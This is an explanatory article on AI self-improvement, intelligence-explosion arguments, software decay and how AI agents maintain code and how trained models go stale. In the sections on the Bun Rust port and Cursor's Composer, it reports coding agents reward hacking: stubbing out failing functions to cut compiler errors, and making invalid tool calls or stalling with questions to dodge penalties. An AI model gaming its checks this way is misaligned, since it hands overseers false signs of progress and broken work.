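# AI Self-Improvement and Software Decay

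## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make AI systems better. The term covers anything from a chatbot correcting its own draft to a machine designing its successor without human help. It has become a practical subject because AI companies now use their own models to do much of their programming. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into its shared codebase.

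Ordinary software tends to get worse over time. An unmaintained program stops working properly as the operating systems and file formats around it change, and a program that people keep changing becomes harder to change. The computer scientist Meir Lehman described this pattern in a series of laws from 1974 onwards. AI systems are also software, but they have kept improving. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours.

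### Inside a coding agent

A program is a list of instructions that people write and can edit line by line. A trained model consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which turn a piece of text into a prediction of the text that should follow. An ordinary program called the training code, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. Later rounds of training reward answers that pass some check. When training stops, the weights stop changing, and in most products the model learns nothing lasting from the conversations that follow.

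On its own, such a model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in their survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs only once.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the export button in an app does nothing. The harness passes the complaint to the model along with a list of tools. The model replies with a request for a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then writes a change, and the harness runs the app's tests and returns any errors. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The tests are the verifier, the general term for whatever judges an output or a change. A proof checker, a person or another model can also be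 the verifier.

This agent could help make a better coding agent in several ways. Its harness is an ordinary program, so the agent can edit it as easily as it edits the export button. It cannot usefully edit its own weights directly, but it can write examples and exercises for training the next set. It can also work on the training code or run experiments that help researchers decide what to try next.

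AI progress and software decay conflict much less than they appear to, because decay happens to one program over its life, while AI has progressed largely by replacement. Companies train a new model with more computing power, better data and better methods, and retire the old one. A stored model does not improve, and its harness ages like any other code. It is still unclear how much of the work of replacement AI systems can take over, and whether each replacement then makes the next one easier.

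### Five claims that share a name

The claim that an AI system "improves itself" may mean that the system reached a better answer within one task, made a lasting change, or made a change that left it better at making further changes. It can also mean that AI progress now speeds up without outside help, or that AI capability is about to grow explosively. These claims need very different evidence, and writers often support a stronger claim with evidence that only establishes a weaker one.

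An AI system can improve an answer without improving itself. For example, a coding agent whose first repair fails a test might read the error and write a second repair that passes. Chen and colleagues note that this gain disappears when the episode ends. Showing that the answer improved at all requires scoring the first and last drafts with a check that the model does not control. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. Almost all the newer systems in their survey tie revision to some outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

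A change lasts when it alters the harness or the weights that the next task will use. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-day process at the company Weco AI in which one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's harness. Each rewritten agent worked through a set of machine-learning and programming tasks on a fixed budget. The process kept a rewrite only if the agent's solutions, graded on data the agent had never seen, beat the best grade so far. It kept seven rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's staff had developed over two years.

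The fixed budget rules out gains that come only from a larger budget. The hidden data make reward hacking harder, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Still, luck can inflate a score that is used both to choose the best agent and to report how well it did. Four outside benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide stronger evidence. The final agent improved on its starting point in all four, and matched or beat the staff's agent.

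None of that makes the new agent better at rewriting agents. In the eight-day run, the staff's agent did all the rewriting, running on a more capable model. When Srikanth and colleagues used one of the improved agents instead, it produced further rewrites that passed the test, but because of noise and cost they could not tell whether it was better or worse at rewriting than the staff's agent.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this harder claim directly. Their system is a single program with two parts, one that solves tasks and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. They let it evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task-solver for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.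 The median gain in grading accuracy over five runs was 0.630. The original rewriter, from before the system evolved, produced no gain in the same number of attempts.

To find out which part accounted for the skill, the team moved the evolved rewriter and the evolved task-solver separately. The rewriter alone gave a gain of 0.620, and the task-solver alone gave 0.100. The rewriter had added several things to itself, including a log of which changes had helped and a written memory of why.

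This is about the clearest existing demonstration of a system getting better at making changes, but it is a small one. The original agent scored zero on the mathematics task because it did not give its grades in the required format, so part of the evolved rewriter's advantage came from fixing a formatting problem. When the whole program could keep evolving for 200 rounds, agents with the head start reached 0.640 and agents without it reached 0.610, a gap that chance could explain. The inherited skill made improvement faster, but it is unclear whether it raised the level agents could eventually reach. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

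A system can improve itself and still run out of improvements to make. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Self-sustaining acceleration requires gains that don't run out in this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

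There is no established case of this in AI, and the closest historical case is human population growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's study of the past million years, over which the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size. Larger populations produced more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported larger populations.

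The test for AI is whether progress would keep speeding up if staff and computing power stayed level. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can handle now doubles about every four months, down from seven. But companies were adding researchers and chips over the same period, so we can't tell from this trend alone. By the rough calculation of Cunningham and colleagues, a one-point rise in a standard index of model capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, and think it has been rising. If they are right, AI is helping to improve itself, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where each gain in research ability begins to outweigh the growing difficulty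 of further progress, not at a particular level of intelligence.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if one coding agent takes a year to build a better successor, the successor takes six months to build the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit within two years. Physical limits would interfere long before that point, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The models are meant to describe part of the growth and then stop being accurate.

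Evidence for an explosion, in the looser sense, would have to show capability rising faster with each of several generations of systems, and over a wide range. A single year of fast progress would not be enough, because an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then slow when data, chips or people run short.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever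 need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

The argument's premises imply that the machine can design a better machine. Ord points out that the explosion needs a further, unstated step, in which the better machine designs a still better one and its successor does the same. Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably". If ideas become harder to find, or if some other input runs short, each machine could still design a better one while the pace of improvement falls.

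John von Neumann proposed a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below it, the process degenerates, and above it, "if properly arranged", the process can become explosive. Yampolskiy quotes the passage, which was published only in 1966, after von Neumann's death. On this view, decay and runaway growth are possible outcomes of the same process, and which one occurs depends partly on the system's size.

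Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the idea in engineering terms. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. In his default scenario, one such system rewrites itself into superintelligence very quickly. In present practice, by contrast, the work is spread across people, agents, test suites and data centres, and the product is usually a new model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore uses "self" to describe the structure of the process, in which AI is an input and better AI is the output.

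### What recursive self-improvement means

Authors disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which they say has not happened. Ord includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where the AI builds a new system instead of editing its own files, and where the gains taper off. Yampolskiy requires a system to get "better at getting better", and excludes one that only buys more memory. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery by which they improve. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term where they can, because its loosest reading fits almost any technology in human history.

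The same facts may or may not count as recursive self-improvement, depending on the definition. Anthropic's engineers practise it every working day by Ord's definition, but nobody does by the definition in Anthropic's own essay.

Here, recursive self-improvement means a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The process counts even if people do part of the work or the gains shrink with each round. Greater AI participation in research is not enough by itself, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the same view. A lasting change also doesn't count if the system's ability to make improvements stays the same.

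In this sense, the hyperagents experiment counts as self-improvement, within its narrow limits, but the eight-day run at Weco AI remains unproven. Most published systems do not qualify. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 of them and found that 69% measure their progress with a check that a machine can run, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that makes the changes is almost always a fixed program, so "the loop improves the system but nothing ...".

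## Why software decays, and what changes when AI maintains it

A program does not wear out the way a machine does. A disk can fail, but a good copy of the program behaves the same way as the original. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) points out that software could run as designed more or less forever if nothing around it changed. Programmers jokingly coined the phrase "bit rot", as if the bits in a file decayed like radioactive atoms.

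Software decay is the loss of a program's usefulness or maintainability over time, caused by changes to the program or its environment. In 1974 Lehman compared it to entropy, a measure of disorder in physics that never decreases in an isolated system. The comparison is only a metaphor, because no physical law makes source code more disordered, and a program is not an isolated system, since people can tidy it. The metaphor fits in one respect, because keeping a large program in order takes continual effort.

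### Changes around a program

Many early computer games used the speed of the processor as a clock. Suppose a game moves a spaceship one step each time the processor finishes a loop of a million instructions. On a processor ten times as fast, the ship moves ten times as fast and the game becomes unplayable, even though its code hasn't changed.

Modern programs depend far more on things outside themselves. A device needs certificates to connect securely to websites, and these certificates expire, so a device that nobody updates eventually can't connect to most of the web. The original SHRDLU, a famous early AI program, can't run on a modern computer because it relied on software libraries that no longer exist.

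People's expectations change too. In *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1994) described a program he had built in 1960. It would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right Bendix computer, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect menus and instant responses. Parnas called this cause of ageing "lack of movement", meaning that the owners fail to keep up with changing needs.

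A program can also get worse during a single run. Programs borrow memory from the computer and should return it when they finish with it. If a program fails to return some of it, the unreturned memory builds up, which programmers call a memory leak. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had such a leak. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes packaging the same small project 2,000 times without restarting Bun. Memory use rose by about 3 megabytes each time and ended at 6,745 megabytes. Restarting a program clears the leaked memory. Parnas treats leaks as separate from ageing and easier to cure.

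### Changes made to a program

The other cause of ageing that Parnas identified is "ignorant surgery". The designer of a program usually has a fairly simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows the concept can find the right place to make a change. People who don't know it make changes that conflict with it. After that, a programmer has to know both the original concept and the exceptions to it. Eventually even the original designers no longer understand the program.

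Sometimes a conflict with the original design is hard to avoid. Eick and colleagues studied software for telephone switches, whose designers had assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place. When mobile phones arrived, programmers had to work around that assumption in much of the system, and each workaround made later changes harder.

Programs also grow, because the easiest way to add a feature is usually to add new code and leave the old code alone. A program with n modules, or separate parts, has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of modules that could affect each other, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of modules. Five modules make 10 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Most of these pairs never interact, but a programmer who doesn't know which ones do has to check.

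Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Suppose a team sorts the 20 modules into four groups of five, and each group interacts with the others only through one agreed interface. Each group contains 10 pairs of modules, which makes 40, and there are 6 pairs of groups, so a programmer has 46 possible interactions to think about instead of 190. Refactoring can also remove duplicate and unused code. But a single hurried patch that bypasses an interface to use another group's modules directly brings back some of the old interactions.

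Repairs can also introduce new errors. Parnas reports that early observers documented systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. If each fix introduces an average of k new errors, and k is below 1, a team that starts with 100 errors needs about 100/(1 − k) fixes to clear them. That is 200 fixes when k is 0.5, and 1,000 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the team should expect never to finish.

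Parnas recommended better documentation, more reviews, and designing programs so that likely changes affect only a small amount of code. He still thought ageing was inevitable, because a team can only design for the changes it foresees, and over the years some change will violate its assumptions.

### Lehman's laws

Not every program needs to change. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, sorted programs into types by how they relate to the world:

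- An S-type program meets an exact specification. An example is a program that places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Once it is correct, there is little reason to touch it.
- A P-type program models a real problem, such as forecasting the weather. Its users judge it against the actual weather, so its developers revise it even if it meets its specification.
- An E-type program becomes part of a human activity, as a payroll system does. Installing it changes the activity, because staff rearrange their work around it and then want new things from it.

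Lehman and his collaborators eventually formulated eight laws for E-type programs, three of which concern decay. The law of continuing change (1974) is that people must keep adapting such a program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity (1974) is that the program grows more complex as it evolves unless people work specifically to prevent it. The law of declining quality (1996) is that the program's quality will appear to fall unless people maintain it rigorously and adapt it to its surroundings.

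All three laws are conditional, predicting decay only for programs that get too little upkeep. This makes them hard to refute, because if a program stays simple, someone can always reply that its developers must have worked to keep it simple.

### Measurements of decay

Eick and colleagues had unusually good data for testing whether code decays, because they had the complete change history of the telephone-switch software. The software was more than fifteen years old and had about 100 million lines of source code in some 5,000 modules. More than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The researchers counted code as decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of the change, the time it took and the quality of the result.

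Eick and colleagues found that changes spread across more of the code as the years passed, and that the boundaries between modules broke down. Large, recent changes accounted for where faults appeared, and measures of decay helped to predict how much effort a change would take. The team called the evidence "mixed but on the whole persuasive". However, part of the organisation had switched from assigning each developer a set of modules to assigning each a feature, to be built wherever it needed code, and this could itself affect how widely changes spread. The team also notes that later changes may simply be harder, and that software can gain value even as it decays, because the changes that damage its structure also add features.

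*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), a companion study of a very large, long-lived system, found that a module's change history predicted its faults better than measurements of the code itself. This supports the idea that changes cause the damage. The evidence is weaker in a study of business programs cited by Eick and colleagues, where complexity, modularity and frequency of change together explained only 12% of the variation in how often programs needed repair.

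A recent test of the law of increasing complexity comes from Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*. They measured what they call structural erosion, which is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few overgrown functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions it contains. The team gave each function a mass:

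mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, giving it a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and ten small functions with a mass of 12 each. Its erosion is 120/240, or 0.50. A programmer then adds a feature with four decisions and 44 lines. Putting it inside the big function raises that function's mass to 16 × √144 = 192 and erosion to 0.62. Putting it in a new function lowers erosion to 0.44 and gives users the same feature.

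Orlanski and colleagues sampled 13,667 changes from the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion, which measures how concentrated a project's complexity is, rose over time in 53% of the projects. Total complexity may still have grown in the others, but many human teams clearly avoid rising erosion.

### Clean-up and rewriting by AI

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-standing estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. If AI agents make maintenance much cheaper, Lehman's laws give some reason to expect slower decay. But agents also make it cheaper to add code, and each addition could damage the design.

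The best evidence that AI can slow decay comes from work that people had been putting off. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. That is one person's guess, but the relevant comparison is probably with not doing the work at all, since Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

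Rewriting the whole program is a more drastic remedy, and doing it by hand has a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old program keeps gaining features while the team writes the new one, so a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

In May 2026, Sumner ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. In Zig, programmers must specify where the program releases memory. If they forget, memory leaks, and if they release it twice, the program may crash. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, adds most of this clean-up itself and rejects many of the mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who now works there, did much of the port with an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

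He spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tried it on three files. After that, dozens of copies of Claude went through all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies did not see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Compiling the result produced about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of tasks. Then the agents worked through Bun's failing tests.

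The port depended on those tests, which make more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript instead of Zig, so the same tests could check the new version. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and says he didn't skip or delete any. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

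The agents needed close supervision. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This is a simple case of reward hacking, since the error count fell without the program working any better. They also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

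The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In the memory test, its memory use levelled off at about 609 megabytes. The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that checked a result and updated a record in the same step. In Zig the line always ran, but the Rust compiler removes that kind of check from the finished product, so the update was removed too. The Rust version has run inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own installed copy.

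The port was deliberately limited in how much decay it could cure. Sumner had the agents copy the structure of the Zig code closely, so that developers who knew the old program would recognise the new one. This kept the team's knowledge of the design useful, but it also preserved any weaknesses. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator Andrew Kelley suggests there may be some, recalling that Sumner used to jump into problems too early, with "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the bugs either, and notes that other projects written in it do not have them. The team plans to rework the code gradually into more natural Rust.

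Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. It expects Claude's code to be better within a year, though it says its staff do not fully agree on this. These opinions come from inside a company that sells the model. They also concern the code as it is now, and it is harder to judge whether the code will hold up after years of further changes.

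### Agents that build on earlier AI code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites several large analyses of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which found more duplicated code and more frequent rewriting of code as AI assistants spread. These trends are somewhat concerning, but they may have causes other than AI, so Patel and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

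The researchers started from 1,377 programming tasks drawn from real projects. For each task, they deleted the code inside the functions that the task would require changing. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted the original task twice, starting once from the agent-written code and once from the human developers' code. If the two versions were equally easy to build on, it should have done about equally well both times.

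The agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on long tasks that involved many files. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64% of the time. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which attempt would succeed. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, and the first round of tests had missed them.

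The human code may have had an advantage. The follow-up tasks came from the same projects, so the tests for them may suit the original code in ways that the earlier tests did not check. The human version may also have been in the models' training data. Because agents did all the follow-up work, the experiment does not show which version a person would find easier to change.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested agents on longer stretches of maintenance. Each of the 100 tasks in their SWE-CI benchmark starts from an old version of a real project and aims for one that is, on average, 233 days and 71 changes later. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, another changes the code, and they repeat this up to 20 times. The main score measures how many of the tests the program passes after each round. It can give later rounds more weight, so that early shortcuts that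 cause problems later lower the score more.

Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. But each company's newer models all scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. On the tasks they solved, most models followed surface conventions such as naming rules better than the human developers had, but all 20 did worse on an index of maintainability. They also changed fewer lines than the humans, which Chen, Xu and colleagues interpret as a failure to invest in the structure of the code.

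Part of this probably comes from the prompt, which limited the programming agent to necessary changes and barred it from running tests. A human developer under those rules would also tend to write small patches and break things without noticing.

In both of these experiments, the agents began with a design that people had made, whereas in SlopCodeBench they build on their own. Each of its 36 problems starts with an empty folder and a description of a program to write. The agent then gets a series of new requirements and must extend the code it has already written. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other programming languages, so an agent that designed its first version only for Python has a lot to redo. At each step the agent sees the code but not its earlier conversation, so it is in the position of Parnas's maintainer who never knew the original concept.

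None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier steps, at 14.8% of the 196 steps. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, against 0.34 for the human projects. They were also 2.3 times as verbose, meaning a larger share of their lines was duplicated or needlessly wordy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

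Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human ones. The comparison is rough because each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a single change to a mature project may be tiny. The difference in the level of erosion is better evidence, though it still comes from comparing new programs with established ones.

Asking for better code helped a good deal. When the team gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its code's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity came close to the human level. But it then passed every test at only 9.2% of the steps, and each step cost about 11% more. Most of the models tested this way started with better code, but quality still fell as the program grew.

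The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench asked only for working features, so the agents extended programs without any separate upkeep. Lehman's law of increasing complexity predicts decay under those conditions, whoever writes the code. In the Bun port and Anthropic's 800 fixes, by contrast, people assigned agents to upkeep and had good ways to check the results. This suggests that AI will speed up decay where teams use it mainly to add features, and can slow it where they also use it for repair. The models are also changing quickly, and none of these three benchmarks included the model that ported Bun.

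Tests cannot check whether anyone still understands the program. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of its code. It has added an automated reviewer, and its retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. But catching bugs does not give the staff an understanding of the design. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Agents may be able to make up for the staff's lack of understanding by rereading the code before every change. It will take years to find out, because the telephone-switch study drew on more than fifteen years of changes, and the Rust version of Bun dates only from May 2026.

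## How trained models improve with data and how they go stale

A language model has billions of weights, far too many for people to adjust by hand, so its abilities depend heavily on the examples it is trained on.

### From examples to capability

Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an example reads "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", and the last word is a single token. Given the preceding words, the model assigns "Ulaanbaatar" a probability of 0.1. The loss measures how bad the prediction was and equals the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. A probability of 0.2 would give a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 1 would give zero.

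The training code then calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and the learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. One such step hardly changes the model, but over billions of examples, adjustments that help with only one text tend to cancel out, while those that help with many texts add up. The weights come to capture grammar, facts and ways of solving problems.

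The loss falls in a fairly regular way as the data grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, which is another name for weights.
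- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Models of AI growth also use the letter A for algorithmic efficiency, which is a different quantity.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Refitting the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a chart, gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

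By these figures, doubling the training data for a model with 10 billion parameters from 10 billion to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.436 to 2.333. The probability the model gives to the right token, as a geometric average, rises from 8.8% to 9.7%. Doubling the data from 250 billion to 500 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.119 to 2.087, and the probability rises from 12.0% to 12.4%. The later doubling takes 25 times as much new text and lowers the loss by less than a third as much.

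Loss is only a stand-in for what users care about, but the two are related. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula is less reliable outside the range of the experiments. Even within that range, the original constants make the later doubling worth 0.042 instead of 0.032. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted curves to four sets of training runs and extended them to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Among curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

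The formula also treats repeated text as if it were new, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on fresh text, but that the gains shrink quickly after that. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), too many passes made the loss rise because the models began to fit the quirks of their training text. A company that runs short of text therefore can't make up the shortfall just by repeating what it has.

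### What models learn from their users

Most deployed models do not learn from use, so developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars in computation each time.

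People's use of a model can still improve the next version. Users produce data that help train a better model, which then attracts more users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unusually fast version of this loop at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Each round takes about five hours and begins by collecting billions of tokens from people's sessions with Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights to increase those rewards. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it.

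In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used feedback similarly for its code-completion tool. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

However, users' reactions are an imperfect verifier. The training code at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed both forms of reward hacking and changed the rewards. Other mistakes are harder to catch from users' reactions, because a user may happily keep an edit that contains a security flaw. Users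 also tend to ask for similar things, so a model probably learns less from the millionth request than from the thousandth.

### Changes around a model

A stored model keeps computing the same thing, but the relationship it learned changes over time. This change is called concept drift. For example, a model that predicts hospital waiting times from the number of patients and staff will become less accurate when the hospital buys a second scanner.

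Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of ageing in small predictive models in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired each of four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets on hospital delays, flight delays, weather and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Quality degraded with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, but a simpler linear model stayed accurate throughout.

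Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can trigger ageing but can't fully explain it. The comparison between the two models is weak evidence for this, because a subtle change in the data could harm only the model that relied on the affected pattern. The comparison does show that developers need to monitor a model's errors as well as its incoming data.

In a language model, this kind of ageing is easy to miss because an outdated answer sounds just like a correct one. Llama 2, whose training data end in 2022, named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models on such facts and found that checks based on a model's confidence or consistency were close to useless for telling which facts had changed since its training.

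A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity did much better. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, it ranked the changed one as more suspect 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The models could not have known about later events, so this signal probably reflects how likely each fact was to change. In a simulation where only a fifth of the answers could be looked up, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, while a measure of the model's uncertainty caught 45%.

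A model also knows less about recent material than older material, even within the period its training data cover. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy fell roughly linearly as medical guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that people have written far more about the older guidelines. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites experiments in which newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on questions about the future.

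Web search can give a model current facts without changing its weights. But this only works if the agent searches when it needs to and the model follows the new document instead of its training.

### Changes made to a model

Further training on new data can bring a stale model up to date, but it can also make the model lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because each update lowers the loss on the current examples without protecting the weights that older tasks rely on. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger language models, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives it as one reason companies rarely make major updates to a released model.

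A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed this by training image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and sometimes worse.

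The damage was worse in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings stayed the same. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to anything.

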